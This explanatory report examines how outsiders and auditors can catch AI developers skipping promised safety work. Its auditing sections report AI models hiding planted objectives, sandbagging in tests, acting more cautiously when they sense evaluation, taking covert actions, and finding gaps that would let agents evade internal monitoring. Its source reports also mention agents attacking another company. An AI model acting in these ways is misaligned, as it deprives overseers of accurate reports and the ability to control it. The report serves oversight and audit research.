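| Publish scores for dangerous abilities | A full set of scores | Kept, on paper |

The first two entries give a customer or journalist two exact questions to ask Ardley, which then has to answer truthfully, refuse, or put a false number in writing. The entries don't prove that Ardley skipped the work, because it may have done the work and left out the details.

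### How much developers change without saying so

Zhu used the same kind of comparison to measure how much of a revision developers disclose in their own accounts of it, such as changelogs or announcement posts. The collection holds 43 framework versions and nine companion documents. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

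A change is announced if the developer states in its account which commitment changed and in what direction. Meta, for example, wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A change is partially announced if the developer mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so every twelve, but wrote only that it was adjusting the schedule to fit regulation. A change is silent if the developer does not identify it at all. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. The next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this.

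On the strict reading, partially announced changes count as unidentified. On the lenient reading, only silent ones do. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and these are the results for them:

| Type of change | Not identified (strict) | Not identified (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| All material changes | 252 of 392 (64%) | 118 of 392 (30%) |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 130 of 187 (70%) | 61 of 187 (33%) |
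| Commitments strengthened | 28 of 54 (52%) | 16 of 54 (30%) |
| New commitments | 94 of 151 (62%) | 41 of 151 (27%) |

Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added 173 new commitments. With those included, the share falls to a little under half of all material changes.

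The gap between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears on the lenient reading. Developers were not much more likely to omit a weakening entirely than a strengthening, but they were more likely to mention the subject of the change without saying whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI progress reaching a rate such as twice that of 2020–2024. It replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

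The evidence for the gap is moderate. Zhu's test gives a 2% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. But the test treats every change as independent, even though all the changes in one revision share a changelog, and Zhu acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that this kind of test overstates precision. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, although four of them contain only two to four strengthenings each.

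Longer accounts did not clearly help readers. Accounts with more items tended to identify more of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, solves most of the problem. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic's redline marked all five material changes, while its two written summaries left two of them unidentified on the strict reading. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were unidentified on the strict reading.

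There are several reasons to treat the percentages as rough. Zhu, the sole author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, so no second person coded anything. Claude's developer is also one of the companies studied. Two Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments and often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so these disagreements made little difference to the overall rate. The lenient rate is less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by document section instead of by commitment also lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

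Zhu stresses that leaving a change out of a changelog doesn't prove the developer meant to hide it. Anyone with both versions can still find the change, so the omission mainly affects how many people notice it and how soon.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A mismatch between a framework and a system card can therefore be a legal problem. The Midas Project, a nonprofit whose Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI of breaking this law. OpenAI says it complies.

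#### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the first complaint. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI gave its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that rating, but according to the Midas Project, the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

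OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI interprets the rule as requiring the safeguards only if High cyber risk comes together with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the system card it released with the model. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy, but admitted that it has no definitive test for it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that the rule didn't look ambiguous to him.

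The public documents settle some of this. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) and *Cyber Safety*, its page for software developers, confirm the High rating. *Cyber Safety* states that the rating requires additional safeguards and describes training the model to refuse malicious requests and diverting suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against people who misuse the model, not against a model that deceives its developer. The documents also show that OpenAI published its narrower reading when it released the model, not before.

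They cannot show whether the model had long-range autonomy, or whether OpenAI used safeguards it didn't describe. A regulator or court would have to decide what the rule meant. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's thresholds came up again after two of its models hacked another company in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that experts thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policies required it to pause their development. The experts could now judge the models by what they had done as well as by what OpenAI had published about them.

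#### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. For most of these, it sets out risk tiers from one to three.

Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It said the newer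 document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, but it is less clear whether OpenAI promised to publish them. In the framework, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting, but those details need not include a tier number.

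The complaint is stronger on loss of control as a whole. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control harms are, so readers could reasonably expect some details of that estimate. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* does report that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls. But OpenAI could make this comparison with an older model without estimating the chance of severe harm. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally, assessed the risk some other way or skipped the assessment.

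Both complaints reached the press about five days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and eleven days after that of Astra. In the earlier formula, exposure this fast leaves almost no time for evidence to disappear. But exposure is this fast only when readers can see the omission in a document, and they could not tell from a system card without dates that Ardley had cut its testing to four weeks.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

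Outsiders can also use data from tests that developers run on somebody else's platform. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, ranks the models by scores calculated from these votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. From January to March 2025 they also scraped about 5,800 contests from the live site, recording which models took part and how the models answered questions about their identity. From this they counted the unreleased models that developers were testing under aliases, and found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. Developers did not have to publish the scores of all these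 variants, so they could test many and release the one that did best.

They also compared LMArena's official list of retired models with how often each model still appeared. The list had 47 models, but they counted 205 that LMArena had almost entirely stopped showing to users without notice.

To see how much choosing the best variant could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20.

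LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that every provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. By its own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also says that the two scores for the same model have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is noise.

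That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the best of several noisy scores is how a developer could benefit. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If 27 equally good models had scores that noisy, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average through luck alone. LMArena is right that fresh votes would gradually remove this advantage, but a developer may care most about its rank on launch day. The blogger Simon Willison likewise complained that LMArena didn't address the selection of the best private score in its early replies on social media.

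Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledged this. LMArena was defending its own product. Still, both sides agree that the private testing happened, but disagree about its size, fairness and secrecy. Among other changes, LMArena promised to state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, and to label some scores "provisional" if a developer had tested more than ten models at once. Its September 2025 policy adds a public log of changes to its methods.

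The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer, and its rules allowed the private tests, so none of this was a safety shortcut. A developer could inflate a safety score in the same way, but it would normally run the tests on its own computers, where outsiders have no contest data to scrape.

### What comparison misses

Vague promises are almost impossible to break. Until June 2026, xAI's rule was that it would release a model only if fewer than half of the model's answers on a test called MASK were dishonest. Outsiders could check this by running the test themselves. xAI then replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk, which outsiders can't check. Zhu found that developers had repeatedly removed numbers from the thresholds in other frameworks too.

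A developer can also drop a promise before it becomes inconvenient. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach danger limits. Comparing versions of a developer's policy would reveal such a change, but a developer whose later model meets the weaker rule has not taken a shortcut. The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards they have to meet and verify their own compliance.

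Even a precise promise may tell readers little about the work. If a developer promises to have outside specialists test each model, and names them in the system card, the checker has to mark the promise as kept, whether the specialists had two months and full access to the model or two days and a version with half its tools switched off. Similarly, Ardley's full set of scores satisfied the third promise in its framework, although some came from a model it later trained further.

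Developers that publish less give outsiders less to find. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu traced, so it has no silent revision rate, even though 43 of its 66 material changes to existing commitments weakened them. Anthropic, which explained its revisions and published several redlines, supplied 165 of the 392 changes in the main calculation. Ranking developers by the number of unannounced changes would make Anthropic look worse than xAI, partly because Anthropic disclosed more.

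Checking developers against their promises gives them a reason to promise less. The missing tiers became a story because OpenAI had published a tier system in May. If it had promised only to "assess risks appropriately", the Midas Project would have had no tiers to look for in September. A checker can partly correct for this by also recording what rivals disclose that the developer doesn't. That can embarrass a secretive developer, but it doesn't show that it broke a promise.

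## Auditing from the inside: access, records and tests

The Midas Project could see that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for its new models, but not whether OpenAI had assigned any internally. An auditor with access to internal records could find out. Most research on auditing AI is about finding hidden faults in a model. But a shortcut is something the developer's staff did, so an auditor looking for one often needs old records more than the model itself.

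### How an audit after release proceeds

Suppose an auditor comes to Ardley a year after the release. She starts by settling which claim she will test. Ardley wrote in its system card that it had tested the model extensively and in line with its framework, but hardly any evidence could contradict "extensively". So she asks Ardley to sign a more exact statement that it ran every test in the framework, on the version it released, over ten weeks between two named dates. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that whole assessments be built around such claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. OpenAI likewise thinks that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim a test was meant to check.

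Next she secures the records, before telling Ardley which ones she will examine. She needs a copy of every model version that Ardley tested, the test plan, the logs, the testing staff's messages and the data centre's records of computer use. The usage records are valuable because a different department keeps them. Ten weeks of heavy testing would appear there as ten weeks of usage, so anyone who faked the test log would have to alter those records too.

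The auditor can't read everything, so she takes samples. To find dropped tests, she has to sample from the tests the framework requires rather than from Ardley's log. Suppose the framework requires 200 tests, and Ardley dropped 30 of them, all long trials. The log contains only the 170 tests that took place, so every test she picks from it will be in order. If she picks ten tests at random from the framework and asks for the log of each, she has about an 81% chance of picking at least one that is missing. With twenty, the chance is about 97%.

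Auditors can also use AI to read more of the records, but this has worked only moderately well so far. Three outside researchers investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

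The auditor then reruns some tests on the stored models. Suppose Ardley reported that its model refused 97% of 1,000 harmful requests. In the rerun, the version from before the last round of training refuses 97%, but the released version refuses 91%. With 1,000 requests, chance would rarely move either figure by more than two points. Ardley's published score probably came from the earlier version, unless Ardley ran the original test with extra filters switched on, which the log should record. A score of 97% for the released version would have confirmed the number in the system card, but not how many weeks Ardley spent on testing.

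Interviews help her make sense of all this. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. At Ardley, one tester who says "ask for the long trials" would save the auditor weeks of work. She should interview people separately and ask each of them about the same few weeks.

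Her report should list the claims she confirmed, those she found to be false and those she could not check, with the reason in each case. If Ardley refused without good reason to show her something, Brundage and colleagues think she should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards provide. Otherwise a developer could protect itself by withholding the records that would expose it.

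### What each level of access can reveal

The lowest level of access is the ability to send the model queries and read its answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had a generous version of this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided query access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR had used a similar checklist for GPT-5, and said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that its results were not misleading. Such answers are still the developer's word, though, and Ardley could write "ten weeks" on the form even if that were false.

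This is roughly what an auditor can learn about the shortcuts from the background section at each level:

| Access | Shortcuts it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Inflated scores, if the model does much worse on fresh questions than on published ones | Dates, decisions and most security weaknesses |
| Model internals (the weights, and the activity inside the model as it answers) | Scores that came from a different version; abilities that the model hides in tests | How long testing took and who knew |
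| Training data and logs | Shortened testing; training on test questions; publishing the best of thirty runs; open network routes; unreported escapes | Anything nobody logged, and often who made the decision |
| Staff and messages | Whether management knew; incidents kept quiet; why a commitment disappeared | What people kept out of writing and won't talk about |

An auditor with a deeper level of access can still miss evidence that a shallower level would reveal. She could study the full weights of Ardley's model for a year without learning that testing was cut from ten weeks to four, which she could see within a minute in the testing team's calendar. A developer can therefore grant very deep technical access and still hide the evidence of a shortcut.

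Apollo Research argues for "training-run assessments", in which an outsider examines intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour during training, its reward signals and its training data. It wants these mainly to detect models that scheme against their developers. But the assessments can also cover how the developer responded to warning signs, which could expose a developer who saw a problem and released the model anyway.

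Staff and messages can also show that the developer knew about a shortcut. Logs can show that a test is missing, but the developer may say that a junior engineer forgot it. An email in which management cancels the test rules out that excuse.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, as they acknowledge.

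| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can find | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions; a little internal information; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment; documents that don't match practice |
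| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions, computer use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; safety-related messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
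| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

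Ardley would pass an AAL-1 audit, because the auditor would take its statement about ten weeks largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would probably catch Ardley, because she would repeat a sample of the internal tests and read the release checklist, and the long trials would be missing from both. But AAL-2 assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, so it works against a developer that kept accurate logs but left the bad news out of the system card. If Ardley had written false logs, the auditor might need AAL-3.

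The earlier formula gives an idea of how much audits could achieve. Ardley breaks even on the shortcut at a detection rate of 1.1 a year, and the rate without audits is 0.5. Audits that arrive at unpredictable times, once a year on average, and find the shortcut 60% of the time would add the missing 0.6. This assumes that a finding leads to the full sanction, which it may not if the auditor can't publish it. An AAL-2 audit costs perhaps 0.2% of the $500m that Ardley gains from the shortcut, so I expect access and qualified auditors to be harder to get than money.

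### What developers have let auditors see

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, ran a pilot review inside OpenAI of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

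METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their restrictions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that the monitoring could cover about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. An outsider with only query access could not have produced that estimate, because it concerns OpenAI's internal systems, not the product it sells.

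These findings do not show that OpenAI took a shortcut. If OpenAI had claimed to monitor all this traffic, the estimate would be evidence that its controls were weaker than claimed. But a weakness that OpenAI didn't know about, in a system it had made no such claim about, is a defect rather than a shortcut.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some previous evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The findings describe the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review.

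In November, OpenAI announced a larger programme in which outside evaluators from four organisations would work inside the company as embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months there. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. All four questions are about the models, so the team might come across a skipped test but will not be looking for one.

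The terms also limit the kind of access that best reveals shortcuts. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably worry a tester with doubts about a shortened schedule. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

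Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Some of these grounds are reasonable, but Apollo can't easily check whether OpenAI is using them reasonably without seeing the withheld information.

Anthropic has gone further on paper by giving METR employee-level access with six embedded researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. He argues that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents and would miss things in the areas they never reached. He is right about the volume of documents, but six people could do a lot if they had a narrow claim to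 test. Two of them could perhaps check in a few weeks whether Ardley ran its 200 tests.

### Can auditors find something hidden in a model?

Several research groups have measured how well auditors find things deliberately hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted the automated graders in its training would score highly. This included exploiting the graders' supposed flaws, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They also trained the model not to disclose this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

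Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the team that failed could only send queries. This suggests that greater access helps, but there were only four teams and one model. The experiment also can't show how much the internals and the data each helped, and the data contained documents describing the graders' flaws.

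A follow-up with many more models suggests that access to internals alone does not help much. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of an open model. They trained each behaviour in with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

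| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an existing automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a method that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some extra tools hurt the investigation by producing false leads. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these. On the easiest group of models, tools that use the models' internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they lowered it slightly on models trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest group, average success across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

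The investigator in these tests never saw the training data. One explanation that fits both experiments is that searching the data helped the three successful teams a great deal. Human experts may also be better at such investigations than a small AI model.

Unlike those two experiments, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) penalised auditors for accusing a clean model. A model sandbags when it performs worse in a test than it could. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and three were harmless but had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

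The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability, and the team caught the model it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still got only two of five right. Calling every model harmless would have got three right. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason to be cautious about basing sanctions on such tests. In the earlier calculation, 0.2 mistakes a year nearly doubled the detection rate that Ardley had to face.

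#### What planted defects tell us about real ones

When researchers plant a defect in a model, they can measure how often auditors find it, because they know it is there. An auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether the model has no defects or the audit missed them.

It's unclear whether real defects are easier or harder to detect than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small part of the model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. But the researchers also trained their models to resist questioning, and a defect that arises by accident may have no such protection. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues say that training a model directly to sandbag represents a malicious developer and may produce models that are harder to detect than accidental sandbaggers. So I wouldn't treat 58%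 or 22% as the chance of catching a defect in a real audit. The comparisons between tools are more useful, though even these changed a lot with how the researchers had trained the model.

The tests also measure whether defects are found, and defects can arise without a shortcut. Still, finding a hidden objective in Ardley's model would help an auditor choose what to ask for next. If one of the promised tests should have caught the problem, she can ask for that test's log.

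### What defeats a later audit

Audits get harder with time, even without sabotage. Developers often replace models and change the system around them, including instructions, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. For an audit a year later, the developer must have kept the whole set-up, because the weights alone may behave differently from the product that customers used. The auditor may also need earlier versions of the model. If Ardley had deleted the version from before the last round of training, the auditor could still have found that the released model refuses only 91% of harmful requests, but she could not have shown where the 97% came from.

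Even a perfect copy of the released model would not give an auditor all the evidence needed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend as much on procedures and controls as on the model. An audit after release can reconstruct that internal use, and the procedures and controls around it, only from records.

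Models can also behave differently when they notice that someone is testing them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a new training method cut covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) from 13% to 0.4% in the company's o3 model, but cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results. Krywko describes a related experiment in which researchers at the AI laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, while newer ones no longer did.

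An auditor's rerun may therefore make a model look safer than it was. One remedy is to read transcripts of the model's ordinary use from before the audit. Chiodo recommends sampling a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. This is a serious problem for relying on samples before a release, but it matters less in a later audit, when the auditor is trying to establish what already happened. The remedy only works if the developer kept the transcripts, and customers' privacy may limit how many it can keep or show.

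Deleted logs are the worst of these problems for an auditor checking whether a developer took a shortcut. A model that behaves differently when tested makes one kind of evidence less reliable, but if Ardley's test logs, calendar and usage accounts are all gone, the auditor has only people's memories of how long the testing took.

### How long developers must keep records

Whether Ardley may delete its logs depends on where it operates and what it sells. No law among the main ones for AI developers simply requires them to keep every safety test log for a fixed number of years. The nearest duties are these:

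| Rule | What the developer or its representative must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models from developers outside the EU | Technical documentation, which for the most capable models includes evaluation methods and results | Ten years after release |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including dated and signed test logs | Ten years after release |
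| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs that the system generates in operation | At least six months |
| SB 53 | Information that the developer blacked out of its published safety documents | Five years |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems would suit an auditor well, but they cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not general-purpose models as such, and the EU has given companies time before they apply. For a general-purpose model like Ardley's, the documentation must include evaluation results, so Ardley would have to keep the scores for ten years, but not the raw logs that show when it ran each test. The record-keeping rule in SB 53 covers only what a developer wrote and then redacted. Ardley never wrote in its system card that it had cut the testing, so it has no redacted text about the cut to keep.

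General law fills part of the gap. American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. But a developer that routinely deletes its logs after six months, before anyone suspects anything, may not have broken any rule.

As calculated earlier, a three-year rule would be enough to deter Ardley if it could escape only through the loss of its logs. The same calculation gives these figures for a range of periods:

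| Ardley keeps its test logs for | Expected sanction |
|---|---|
| Six months | $216m |
| Three years | $696m |
| Five years | $792m |
| Ten years | $831m |

If a shortcut gains a developer $500m, a six-month retention period for records is far too short, and extending a five-year period to ten adds very little. To catch shortcuts, legislators would do better to apply a five-year rule to test logs than to lengthen it for documents it already covers.

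Short retention also wastes money spent on audits. If deletion raised the escape rate to 2 a year, hiding would benefit Ardley until the detection rate reached 2.1. Random audits once a year would raise the detection rate only to 1.5, even if they never missed anything.

#### Tamper-evident logs

A retention rule doesn't stop a developer from keeping a false log. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later entry.

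Ardley could do that, since it owns the whole log. So it also has to send the latest hash to an outsider regularly, for example every evening. The outsider learns nothing about the tests from a hash. But if Ardley rewrites last month's entries, the recalculated log will no longer match the hashes the outsider already has. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed this technique for time-stamping digital documents in 1991.

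Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging across a developer's whole infrastructure as part of AAL-4, which they consider infeasible today. Logging only one model's safety tests this way would be much easier, because it involves far fewer records and no special hardware.

Such a log proves that nobody changed an entry after Ardley sent the hash, but not that the entry was true. Ardley could record a trial that never ran, although it would have to do so before sending the hash and make the entry agree with the data centre's accounts. It could also leave a test out. An auditor can detect that only by comparing the log with a list of the tests that should be in it, so Ardley should also deposit a hash of its test plan before testing begins.

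The deposited hashes would also help a careful developer clear itself after an incident. With ordinary logs, it would have to persuade people that it hadn't written them afterwards.

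## Getting auditors to report what they find

An auditor with complete logs and enough access could establish within a few weeks that Ardley had cut its testing from ten weeks to four. But she also has to want to find the shortcut and be free to disclose it. Both are doubtful if Ardley chose her, pays her and can edit her report.

### Why an auditor may find little

An auditor can protect a client without lying. As shown earlier, a random sample of twenty tests from Ardley's framework would very probably expose missing tests, but a sample from Ardley's own log never would. Either way, the auditor can truthfully write that she examined a random sample.

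Her fee gives her a reason to prefer the easier sample. Suppose Ardley pays $1m a year for its audit, $200,000 of this is profit, and the auditor expects five more yearly contracts. If she reports the shortcut and Ardley replaces her, she loses about $1m in profit. If she misses it, she suffers only if somebody else exposes it later, which has a one-in-three chance at Ardley's starting figures. She is therefore better off reporting it only if that exposure would cost her more than $3m. If there is an even chance that people accept her excuse that the sample happened to miss the dropped tests, the figure rises to $6m.

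A large auditor might well lose more than that. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms, which stake their reputation on the accounts they sign, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example supports about as well the opposite view, that fear of losing its reputation won't keep an auditor honest, because Andersen had its whole business to lose and approved the books anyway.

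Letting the developer choose its auditor weakens audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four qualified auditors have a 90%, 70%, 60% and 20% chance of finding Ardley's shortcut. If Ardley can guess these chances, it hires the last one. Unannounced audits about once a year then raise the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.7 and the expected sanction to $389m, which is still less than the $500m gain. If someone else picks the auditor at random, the average chance is 60%, the detection rate reaches 1.1, and Ardley breaks even.

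Auditors who work for free can still depend on developers. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. A developer offended by one report could offer less of both before the next. At a 2024 workshop summarised in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), the researcher and auditor Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers that AI auditors face.

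### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years, while the rest kept the old system.

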